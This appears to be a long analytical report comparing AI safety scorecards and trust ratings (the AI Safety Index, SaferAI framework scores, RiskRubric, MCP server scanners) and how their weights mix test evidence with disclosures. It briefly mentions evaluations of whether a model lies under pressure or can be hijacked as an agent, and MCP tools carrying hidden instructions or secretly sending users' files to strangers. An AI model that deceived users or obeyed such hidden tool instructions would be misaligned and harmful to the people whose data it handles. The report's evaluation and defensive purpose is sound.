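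The rule penalises secrecy directly, but danger only to the extent that owners of dangerous systems are more likely to refuse access. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and the owners of 20% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones refuse access (all figures here are invented). A refusal then lowers the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 33%. Suppose also that assessors with full access find a "Lagging" result in 10% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. A system whose owner grants access and that gets a "Lagging" result then has about an 18% probability of being safe. It is more likely to be unsafe than a system whose owner refused, but it gets the higher rating.

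A good argument for Kim and colleagues' rule is that if assessors skipped the topics they couldn't rate, every company would have a reason to hide its worst one. Under the rule, hiding a "Lagging" result lowers the rating from 2 to 1, so a company that has agreed to an assessment never gains by hiding one. A company could still refuse to be assessed. One expert Kim and colleagues interviewed said they could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

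Assessors can also lack access when nobody is hiding anything. Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The company had already retired the tagging tool, and both projects had lost staff who knew about early decisions. Kim and colleagues interviewed 11 people but didn't collect the data, performance results or documentation needed to judge outcomes. A strict reading of their rules would give both systems a 1.

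"Inadequate access" describes missing evidence more accurately than a zero or an average, because it doesn't imply how the system would have done. The problem is placing it at the bottom of a scale that otherwise measures quality. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion, which is different from concluding that the accounts are wrong. An AI assessor could similarly leave the system unrated and explain whether the owner refused access, the records were lost, or nobody had asked for them.

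The number causes more trouble if someone copies it without the label. For example, if a rating service converted the four ratings to 0, 33, 67 and 100 to use in an average, it would enter a zero for every system the assessors couldn't fully examine.

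## Company scorecards and the AI Safety Index

People who compile a company scorecard have to decide how to combine evidence from the company's policies, products and public record with any benchmark results for its models. The AI Safety Index is one of the broadest of these scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its fourth edition in July 2026, using evidence available up to 3 June. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

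### How seven reviewers produce one grade

The Institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey. They organized the evidence into a set of grading sheets for each domain and gave the sheets to seven outside experts on AI and its governance, who gave each company a letter grade for each domain they covered. Written standards defined each letter, but the indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so one expert could base a grade mostly on benchmarks and another mostly on lawsuits.

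The staff then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Small differences in overall scores don't mean much. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI got an F because it scored 0.65 and a D- required 0.7. If three reviewers graded one of its domains and one of them had given it a D+ instead of an F, the domain score would have risen by 1.3 / 3 = 0.43 and the overall score by 0.07, enough for a D-. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

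### What the 37 indicators measure

Only four of the indicators are results from testing models. All four belong to the Current Harms domain, which has nine indicators and counts for a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers gave every indicator in the domain equal weight, the benchmarks' share of the total would be:

4/9 × 1/6 = 7.4%

The same calculation gives a share for each kind of evidence in the index. Someone else might sort a few of the indicators differently.

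| Evidence | Indicators | Share with equal weights in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Results on four safety benchmarks** | 4 | 7.4% |
| **How the company tests its models**, including outside testing and bug bounties | 6 | 16.7% |
| **Product features**, such as watermarks and privacy settings | 3 | 5.6% |
| **Conduct**, such as safety incidents, military work, treatment of whistleblowers and lobbying | 4 | 9.5% |
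| **Pledges, codes and questionnaires** | 5 | 8.3% |
| **Policies, plans, disclosures and research** | 15 | 52.5% |

With these weights, a company that went from F-level to A-level results on all four benchmarks would gain 0.30 points overall. Mistral would rise from 0.33 to 0.63 and still fail. Reviewers could give the benchmarks more weight, but even if a reviewer ignored everything else in Current Harms, the benchmarks would make up at most a sixth of the overall score.

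With equal weights, the benchmarks' share also fell, from 9.5% in the previous edition (winter 2025) to 7.4% in 2026, because the Institute added two indicators to the existing 35, one on safety incidents and one on military use, and put both in Current Harms.

The domain as a whole influences the overall scores about as much as its weight suggests. Its effective weight, or share of the differences between the nine overall scores, is about 16% when calculated from the published letter grades.

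The six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain also concern tests, but mainly how thorough they are and whether outsiders take part. A company could do well on them by reporting an alarming result from a careful test. But the standard for an A also includes "no serious harm potential", so reviewers had to grade both the quality of the testing and the danger of the model with a single letter. For example, Meta reported that its Muse Spark model reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats before safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. One reviewer could raise Meta's grade for finding and publishing this, while another could lower it because of the risk itself.

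### The benchmark results that reviewers saw

The Current Harms sheets contain results from four sets of tests. HELM Safety combines five benchmarks of harmful behaviour. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests in 314 risk categories taken from regulations and company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, has a dashboard with six tests, including tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent and whether a model lies under pressure.

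| Company | Overall | Current Harms | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.66 (C+) | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| **OpenAI** | 2.28 (C) | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 2.01 (C) | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| **Meta** | 1.32 (D+) | D- | None | None | None | None |
| **Z.ai** | 0.88 (D-) | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
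| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0.87 (D-) | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| **xAI** | 0.65 (F) | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.47 (F) | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| **Mistral** | 0.33 (F) | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

These are reported tests. The sheets name the benchmarks' creators and the dates, between 14 and 31 May, when the Institute's staff retrieved the results. They omit who ran the tests, how many attempts each model had and which safeguards were on. They do identify GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as the judges for four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks. The makers of these models, OpenAI and Meta, are among the nine companies in the index.

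The model also changes from sheet to sheet. For xAI, the benchmark results are for Grok 4.3, the sheets on watermarking and privacy cover Grok 4.2, and the Risk Assessment sheets cover Grok 4.1. The benchmarks tested Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview, while most other sheets describe Qwen 3.5 Max. Most sheets on DeepSeek cover V4, but the one on the company's published instructions to its model covers V3.2. These differences matter less for a company's grade than they would for a single product's, but a reader can't assume that the model with a good benchmark result is the one whose safety testing the reviewers assessed.

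Some of the numbers need explanations that the sheets don't give:

- **Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on BBQ**, the part of HELM Safety that tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. Guessing would have produced some correct answers, so the software probably couldn't read Gemini's answers. Gemini's average of 0.87 leaves the zero out. With it, the average would be 0.70, and Gemini would drop from a tie for fourth to seventh of eight.
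- **Gemini's AIR-Bench average is 0.77, but its scores in the four risk areas run from 0.81 to 0.85.** An average can't be lower than every number that goes into it, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a different run.
- **Alibaba's CAIS average covers only five of the six tests.** The missing one is the test of hijacking agents, on which the other models scored between 41.5 and 90.9. A result in that range would have given Alibaba an average between 53.9 and 62.1, or anywhere from fourth to seventh place.
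- **The CAIS virology score seems to run backwards.** The sheet defines it as how often a model refuses dangerous questions, which would make a high score good, but then averages it with tests on which low scores are good. The numbers are presumably the share of questions that models did *not* refuse. A reviewer who took the definition literally would have thought that Mistral, with a score of 100, refused every one.

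None of these problems could change a company's overall score much, because the benchmarks carry so little weight. But they could mislead a reader who uses the sheets only for the test results.

### Where the rankings and the tests disagree

Meta ranks fourth overall, well ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, although both have a C- on Current Harms and Meta has a D-. Meta makes up the difference in the other five domains, mainly with its safety framework, governance and risk assessment. This is compensation, the offsetting that any average allows. For Z.ai to draw level with Meta, Current Harms would need to count for somewhere between 38% and 49% of the total instead of 17%. (The range is wide because the Institute publishes domain grades only as letters.)

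The sheets have no benchmark results for Muse Spark, so they don't show that Meta's models did worse on safety tests. The reviewers' comments on Meta in this domain concern children's safety, including chatbots that acted as sexual companions and a New Mexico jury verdict that cost the company $375 million. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. Before the trial, Meta had asked the court to bar any mention of its AI chatbots. The verdict is good evidence about how Meta treats young users, but much weaker evidence about how Muse Spark responds to a dangerous request.

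xAI and Google DeepMind make a better test of how much the benchmarks mattered. In the sheets they tie on three benchmarks, and xAI does better on the fourth, yet Google got a C and xAI an F. (If Gemini's AIR-Bench average should be above 0.8, one of the ties becomes a win for Google.) The difference seems to come from incidents. According to news reports in the sheets, researchers found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had created about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children.

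In this case, the surface evidence was more informative than the tests. The four benchmarks mainly cover text and agents' actions, and none appears to test whether a model will edit a photograph to undress someone. A rater who used only these benchmarks would have given xAI and Google about the same grade and missed one of the worst AI safety failures of the year.

Incident records tend to favour little-known companies. Mistral's only entry is a theft of its source code, which shows little about how its models behave. But Mistral also came last on all four benchmarks, so its F doesn't depend on the incident record.

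Alibaba did better than Google on every benchmark, although its advantage on the CAIS tests depends on the missing result. Google still has the higher Current Harms grade and more than twice the overall score. Google's overall lead comes largely from its testing, published safety framework and disclosures. These are advantages in a supplier, but they don't show which model is more likely to refuse a harmful request, so an engineer choosing between Gemini and Qwen could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the overall grades.

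### Credit for making promises

One of the Future of Life Institute's main findings is that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring statements that don't match their companies' conduct, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

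But the Information Sharing domain includes five indicators that companies can satisfy largely by signing or submitting something. These are a report to the G7, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and the Institute's own survey. With equal weights, they would count for 8.3% of the overall score, slightly more than all four benchmarks.

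The Seoul commitments are the clearest example of this problem. Companies that signed agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they will identify and manage severe risks. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed. Two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, have published no framework, but the indicator still records that they signed. Reviewers marked both companies down in the Safety Frameworks domain, though companies with no framework still gained some credit there for signing general commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference".

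A company might refuse to sign the superintelligence statement because it is reckless, or because it thinks a ban would be bad policy. Giving credit for signing therefore rewards agreement with a position on AI policy as well as openness about risk.

Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one. Answering satisfies an indicator and can also help a company in other domains by giving reviewers more material. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, used the survey to share details of whistleblowing policies that they hadn't published in full. Alibaba didn't return the survey, but its entry on incidents in the sheets includes survey answers about emergency drills and a 24-hour duty roster. These may have been meant for Z.ai's entry, which comes just before Alibaba's.

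There is a reasonable case for counting the survey, since some of its questions concern things that only the company knows. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, also argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. These are reasons to encourage companies to answer, but a company that answers may still have an unsafe product.

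### What the Institute can and can't check

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of these limits. Its staff can't independently verify companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful. They also find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. For the same reason, the index leaves out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights from theft.

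The index includes some checks on the documents. Reviewers looked at how companies have treated whistleblowers as well as at their whistleblowing policies. They concluded that the record didn't match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, which a checklist based only on policies would have missed. They criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company.

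Defenders of the index can also point out that it grades companies, not products. The Future of Life Institute says the index is meant to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, and to press companies to improve them. Tests of a model can't show how its developer makes decisions, so a scorecard with that purpose should rely mainly on documents, interviews and records. The Institute also publishes every domain grade and the evidence behind it, so readers can disregard the overall grade. It calls benchmark results "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", and one reviewer described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality".

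This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the index should consist mostly of tests. It works less well for the overall grade, which most people will see first. Axios gave the overall grades near the top of its story and didn't report any benchmark results. The Institute itself announced that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", rather than on safety practices, which a reader could reasonably take as a statement about Mistral's models. That reading matches Mistral's benchmark results, but the same reading would be wrong for Alibaba.

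Mistral objected that the approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add whatever controls they need. The index penalises releasing a model's weights under one indicator, because anyone can then remove the safeguards, but rewards it under the privacy indicator, because customers can run the model on their own machines. Openness also doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance or its missing safety framework. Axios raised the concern that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Reviewers with other views might weigh military work or plans for superintelligence differently.

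### Scoring safety frameworks on their text

A narrower scorecard can avoid some of these problems because its compilers don't have to weigh lawsuits against policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed only the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk.

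SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used all of a company's public documents, including model cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped model cards and research papers from the new assessment. They argue that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a model card may describe something the company did once. They also argue that counting every publication favours large companies that publish a lot.

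The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks, and assigns responsibility. Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so companies and critics can dispute them individually.

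Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored under 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had written down for each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria with equal weights, and two companies:

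| | Names a risk officer | Defines acceptable risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |
| **Company B** | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| **Best of each** | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

For the real frameworks, the "best of each" score is 54%, three times the median. This is good evidence against any company's claim that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. It also means that a company at the median could triple its score by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, without changing how it works.

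The researchers acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could score well with a danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also score well and then ignore its framework. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. A draft of its framework included specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

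Two other details affect how much readers can rely on the ranking. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The AI Safety Index reviewers criticised the newer version for weakening the promise to pause.

The choice of evidence changes the order of companies here too. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but Google is well ahead in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, and Google's used more discretionary language. Other scorecards also count safety research and model cards, where Google does better. Both rankings can be right, because a company can do good safety research and still avoid firm commitments.

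### Checking promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models, protecting their weights and watermarking AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the companies kept them, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. OpenAI met 83% of the indicators, Apple met 13%, and the average was 53%.

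This method comes closer to measuring conduct than the assessment of frameworks does, because a company had to publish evidence that it had acted. But that evidence is still the company's own account, and the researchers used no news reports or outside tests. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the disputed scores by discussion and attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

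A company could also earn points for indicators that didn't apply to it. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated images and audio. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, and many of them earned the four points for that reason. Those points are worth 13 percentage points, which equals the total score of Apple, which does make such models and earned none of the four.

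The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The AI Safety Index reviewers, who also considered lawsuits and news reports, judged Meta's record on children much more harshly.

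The average score for the commitment to protect model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, which the text lists among those with 0% but the detailed table gives 100%. Scoring Palantir at 100% instead of 0% on this commitment also raises its overall score from 37% to 47%.

### What a high score allows a reader to infer

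Four companies appear in all three scorecards:

| | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | C |
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% | C |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% | D+ |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they are based on different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with an ideal taken from much older industries. All three groups ranked the companies in roughly the same order, but their findings aren't independent. They read many of the same kinds of company documents, and the Future of Life Institute based its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

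A reader can infer from a high framework score that a company has made specific commitments in writing. Employees, journalists and regulators can quote those commitments if the company breaks them. The commitments may become more useful as laws make the frameworks enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

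A high score on the White House commitments indicates that the company has published evidence of at least some action on most of them. The score doesn't show how much the company did, how well it worked, or whether the company would have done the same without signing.

A company with a low framework score has a vague or incomplete framework, even if its engineers are careful, because the researchers could read the whole document. A low White House score is less conclusive, since the company may have broken its promises or kept them without telling anyone.

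## Letter grades and trust scores for models and agent tools

Before building a product on an AI model or connecting an agent to its email, a business needs to know about that model or tool more than about the company behind it. Several security organisations publish trust ratings for models and tools. These ratings combine test evidence and surface evidence in very different proportions, and the final grade rarely shows how much each contributed.

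### How RiskRubric graded models in 2025

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud and AI security, launched RiskRubric with the security company Noma in September 2025. RiskRubric grades AI models from A to F. Reavis (2025) describes two main sources of evidence: automated red-teaming, in which software attacks the model with prompts written to make it fail, and open-source intelligence, which is publicly available information.

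RiskRubric scores each model from 0 to 100 on six "pillars" and combines the scores into a total and a letter grade. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) explains what the raters do for each pillar, so the pillars can be sorted by kind of evidence.

| Pillar | Weight | What the raters do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | 15% | Check published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms | Surface |
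| **Reliability** | 20% | Repeat prompts and measure how much the answers vary | Test |
| **Security** | 25% | Try prompt injections, jailbreaks and hostile code | Test |
| **Privacy** | 20% | Test whether the model asks for personal data or leaks its training data | Test |
| **Safety** | 15% | Send adversarial prompts to check the filters for harmful content | Test |
| **Reputation** | 5% | Track the model's history and improvement | Surface |

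By this count, tests make up 80% of the score. The true share is probably lower, because some of the tested pillars seem to include surface evidence. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) also lists automated scans of a model's code, which presumably count towards security, and an assessment of data retention, which usually depends on the company's policy. But "history and improvement" might include results from earlier rounds of testing, which would raise the share.

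RiskRubric relies on tests far more than the AI Safety Index does. Benchmark results account for about 7% of the Index's overall score if every indicator in a domain counts equally. RiskRubric's raters also run the tests themselves, with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial prompts per model. A RiskRubric grade is therefore much better evidence of how a model behaves than a company scorecard is.

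RiskRubric's evidence from public documents is weaker than its evidence from hands-on tests. Developers don't have to submit anything, according to *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) by Harmonic Security, which helped build the service. A low transparency score may therefore reflect an incomplete search for documents.

In September 2025 the models' total scores ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81. Safety scores varied the most, so safety may have accounted for more of the differences between models than its 15% weight suggests.

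Models with good security scores almost always had good safety scores too, and Hugging Face concludes that stronger security controls directly reduce harmful output. That may be true, but the tests for both use adversarial prompts. A model that resists jailbreaks well would do well on both, so the two scores may partly measure the same ability.

Buyers can act on the overall grade or score, or on the scores for individual pillars. Gal Moyal of Noma told ReversingLabs that teams could choose A-rated models for highly sensitive applications and C-rated models, with additional controls, for lower-risk ones. Hugging Face similarly suggests setting a minimum total, such as 75. Reavis gives an example in which the security team uses the pillar scores, adding monitoring if a model scores low on transparency and tightening input checks if it is vulnerable to prompt injection. The total alone would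 not show the team which of these problems a model has.

### How the 2026 weights changed the ranking

In June 2026 the Alliance announced a second version. Catteddu (2026) explains in *RiskRubric Updates* that the reputation pillar "conflated vendor track record with model behavior". A new pillar, excessive agency, replaces it and covers whether a system stays within its intended scope. Security's weight falls from 25% to 20%, and each of the other five pillars gets 16%.

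Dropping reputation was reasonable because a developer with a clean record can still release a badly protected model. But much the same objection applies to transparency, whose weight rose from 15% to 16%. Licence terms and training disclosures are also facts about what the developer did, not evidence that the model can resist an attack. A buyer may well need those facts for other reasons, such as finding out whether the licence allows commercial use.

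The new weights also let transparency offset more failures in security tests. In the first version, one transparency point offset 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 security points. In the second, it offsets 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. A developer that gained 30 transparency points by publishing more about its training data could offset an 18-point drop in security under the old weights and a 24-point drop under the new ones.

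Suppose a buyer is comparing two models, P and Q. P's developer publishes everything and has an excellent record, but P does only moderately well on the tests. Q does better on every tested pillar, but its developer publishes much less.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | 100 | 40 |
| **Reputation** | 100 | 50 |
| **Every tested pillar** | 70 | 82 |

With the 2025 weights, P ranks first:

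P: 0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.80 × 70 = 76.0

Q: 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.80 × 82 = 74.1

With the 2026 weights, reputation disappears and the tested pillars, now including excessive agency, count for 84%:

P: 0.16 × 100 + 0.84 × 70 = 74.8

Q: 0.16 × 40 + 0.84 × 82 = 75.3

The order flips even though neither model's behavior has changed. A company that requires a total of 75 would have approved P and rejected Q in 2025, and would do the opposite in 2026.

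The example assumes that each model does as well on excessive agency as on the other tests. If Q scored 78 on it instead of 82, P would stay ahead by 0.2 points. With totals this close, small changes in the weights or in one pillar's score can decide which model a company buys. The totals are close even though Q leads by 12 points on every tested pillar and P leads by 60 on transparency.

The Alliance will also adjust the weights depending on whether the product is a model, an agent or a server that provides tools to agents. This is sensible because an agent that can spend money poses different risks from a model that only answers questions. As a result, a score of 75 may be an average with different weights for an agent than for a model.

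### What the confidence index counts

In the first version of RiskRubric, one company's software, or "scanner", produced all the scores. The second version lets several organisations run scanners, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. A new confidence index shows how well supported a score is, based on the number of distinct scanners that contributed to it.

More scanners should catch some errors. If one scanner's software can't read a model's answers and records them all as failures, a second scanner will probably give a very different result, and someone can investigate. Different companies may also think of different attacks.

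But the number of scanners doesn't show what kind of evidence they gathered. Suppose three scanners give a tool full marks for data storage because its maker states that it never stores users' data. For a rival tool, one scanner makes 1,000 test calls, then inspects the machine the tool runs on and finds no stored data. The first tool would have the higher confidence index, even though its three scanners relied on the same unverified statement.

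The confidence index in the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) would be more useful with a label for the kind of evidence. The paper's summary mentions the index but no such label. The published summary of the Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) doesn't mention one either, though it describes attack-based tests and scores that depend on impact, likelihood and how often attacks succeed.

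Scanner operators must keep their raw test results for audit, so an auditor could work out which scores came from tests, but a buyer who sees only the grade and the index could not. Scanners must also give reasonably stable scores when they reassess the same product. This requirement helps catch sloppy testing, but it is easier to meet by reading documents than by running tests. A scanner that rereads the same licence file each week will get the same answer, while a model may respond differently each time someone attacks it.

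The scanner companies also have closer ties to the rating than to one another. Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, reports that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper and helped develop the scoring. Tumeryk also offers AI developers and others its own assessment service based on RiskRubric. It makes sense to consult people who build scanners, because they know what scanners can measure, but they also have a reason to favour indicators that their own software already checks.

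Catteddu lists a rule requiring scanner operators to disclose when they score their own or an affiliate's products. The list doesn't mention products made by the operators' customers.

### Trust scores for MCP servers

The new RiskRubric also covers *MCP servers*, which are programs that give AI agents tools for tasks such as searching a company's files or sending email. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent that uses a malicious or badly written server could leak the files or send unwanted emails.

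Most RiskRubric pillars for models draw mainly on one kind of evidence, but the two kinds are harder to separate for MCP servers. PointGuard AI, which helped to write this part of the framework, lists indicators including the provider's identity, passwords left in the code, and how reliably the tools run. An assessor can check the first two by reading, but has to run the tools to check the third. Another indicator, whether a tool's description is accurate, requires both reading the description and running the tool. If a security score includes both code scans and attacks, a buyer can't tell from the pillar's name which kind of evidence produced it.

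Other organisations already rate MCP servers or have proposed ways to do so. Three of them treat the evidence differently:

| | What it reads | What it runs | What users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CraftedTrust** | Package details, such as the licence, downloads and last update | Tools on servers it can reach, using test inputs | One score, 60% live and 40% static where both exist |
| **MCPBundles** | Tools' names, descriptions and input formats | No tools | A rating and a list of findings |
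| **Rhumb's proposal** | How users log in, what the tools may do and how they report errors | Nothing new, but it tracks the results of current use | A static baseline with live results beside it |

CraftedTrust's maker, Cyber Craft, in *We Scored 5,154 MCP Servers. Here's the Trust Distribution*, gives live results more weight because they are more trustworthy than a maker's claims. Suppose a server scores 40 on the live checks and 95 on the static ones:

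0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 95 = 62

CraftedTrust rates a score of 40 as "Caution" and 62 as "Moderate", so a good licence and a well-written description would move a server with poor live results into a better category. If nobody had probed the server, its overall score would be its static score of 95.

CraftedTrust had probed only 118 of its 5,154 servers and scored another 5,027 from static data alone. The probed servers averaged 76 and those scored from static data averaged 54. This doesn't show that the unprobed servers are more dangerous, because the score for probed servers uses 12 factors, including login security and how the tools handle bad input, while the static score uses seven, including popularity and documentation.

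The live score also contains some surface evidence. Of its 100 points, 22 are for the supply chain, open code and the publisher's identity. If the 60% in the combined score is this 12-factor score, the surface evidence in the total comes to at least:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.22 = 53%

A score described as 60% live would then be at most 47% test evidence. The distinction matters because a high total can include a poor result on one group of checks. Cyber Craft's own server scored 81 out of 100, with 76 of the 78 points for other factors but only 5 of the 22 for the supply chain, code and publisher.

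MCPBundles' *How We Score MCP Server Security* describes a scanner that never calls a tool, so it can safely examine any server, even an obviously hostile one. Calling an unknown tool might delete a file or send an email. The scanner looks for problems such as hidden instructions or a tool labeled read-only whose description mentions deleting things. A language model then looks for subtler manipulation. If the model times out, the scanner publishes the other findings and records that this check did not run, which is more informative than not mentioning it.

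MCPBundles also tried adding a set of pattern-matching rules from Cisco. The rules produced 11 warnings across eight servers, and ten were false alarms, including one about a weather tool whose description mentioned "executing" a query. MCPBundles removed the rules. The trial was a reasonable check for false alarms, but it couldn't measure how many dangerous servers the remaining rules miss.

Scanners that read only a tool's description would most obviously miss harmful servers whose descriptions look honest. For example, a tool might fetch the weather, as its description says, but also send a copy of the user's files to a stranger. CraftedTrust's live checks look for undeclared network connections, so they might catch this tool, unless it made no such connections during testing.

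Rhumb's *Static MCP Scores Are a Baseline. Runtime Trust Is the Missing Overlay* (2026) argues that directories should stop combining such evidence into one verdict. It proposes showing a static score for how a server is built beside recent results, such as whether users can still log in and what kinds of errors they get, with an alert when the two no longer match. The results would include a date range so that buyers could tell how recent they are.

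Rhumb also explains why live results alone aren't enough. A tool that only looks things up and one that can change a company's records might both work 99% of the time, but the second could do far more damage. However, most of Rhumb's live evidence would come from real use, and the weather tool would look healthy as long as it kept returning forecasts, so a directory that adopted the proposal would still need attack tests.

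### A composite of behaviour and disclosure

Researchers also build composites like these, sometimes to show how they can go wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and audits ten models using public evidence. Four are closed, such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six are open-weight, such as Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3.

Each model has a capability score from 0 to 1 and six other scores on the same scale. Four measure behaviour: resistance to a single attack, resistance to 100 attempts, privacy, and avoiding *sycophancy* (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The other two, transparency and auditability, measure what the developer discloses and how far outsiders can check it. The composite safety score is the simple average of these six, so transparency and auditability together make up a third of it.

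Averaging the published scores for each group of models gives the following:

| | Closed models | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| **Behaviour** (four indicators) | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| **Transparency and auditability** | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| **Composite safety score** | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The gap between closed and open models in transparency and auditability is more than twice the gap in behaviour. These two indicators have only a third of the weight but account for 54% of the difference in composite scores. Someone who saw only the composite scores, 0.66 for closed models and 0.50 for open ones, might conclude that open models behave much less safely, when over half of the difference comes from disclosure.

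Including disclosure scores in the composite leaves the ten models in the same order as the average of the four behavioural indicators, but it widens some of the gaps between them. Gemini 3 leads Llama 4 by 0.03 on behaviour and by 0.08 on the composite. The order depends more on which behavioural test is used. Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 score 0.52 and 0.48 on resistance to 100 attack attempts, while the best of the four closed models scores 0.40.

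Ulurmak and Kurban play down the rankings for several reasons. The composite mixes indicators that measure different things. The tests used different prompts, judges and attack methods, so their results aren't equivalent even when put on one scale from 0 to 1. Ulurmak and Kurban also chose the ten models by hand and designed the scoring for transparency and auditability themselves. With so few models, the statistical uncertainty is wide. Open models' failures may also be easier to find, because outsiders can test those models more thoroughly. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately.

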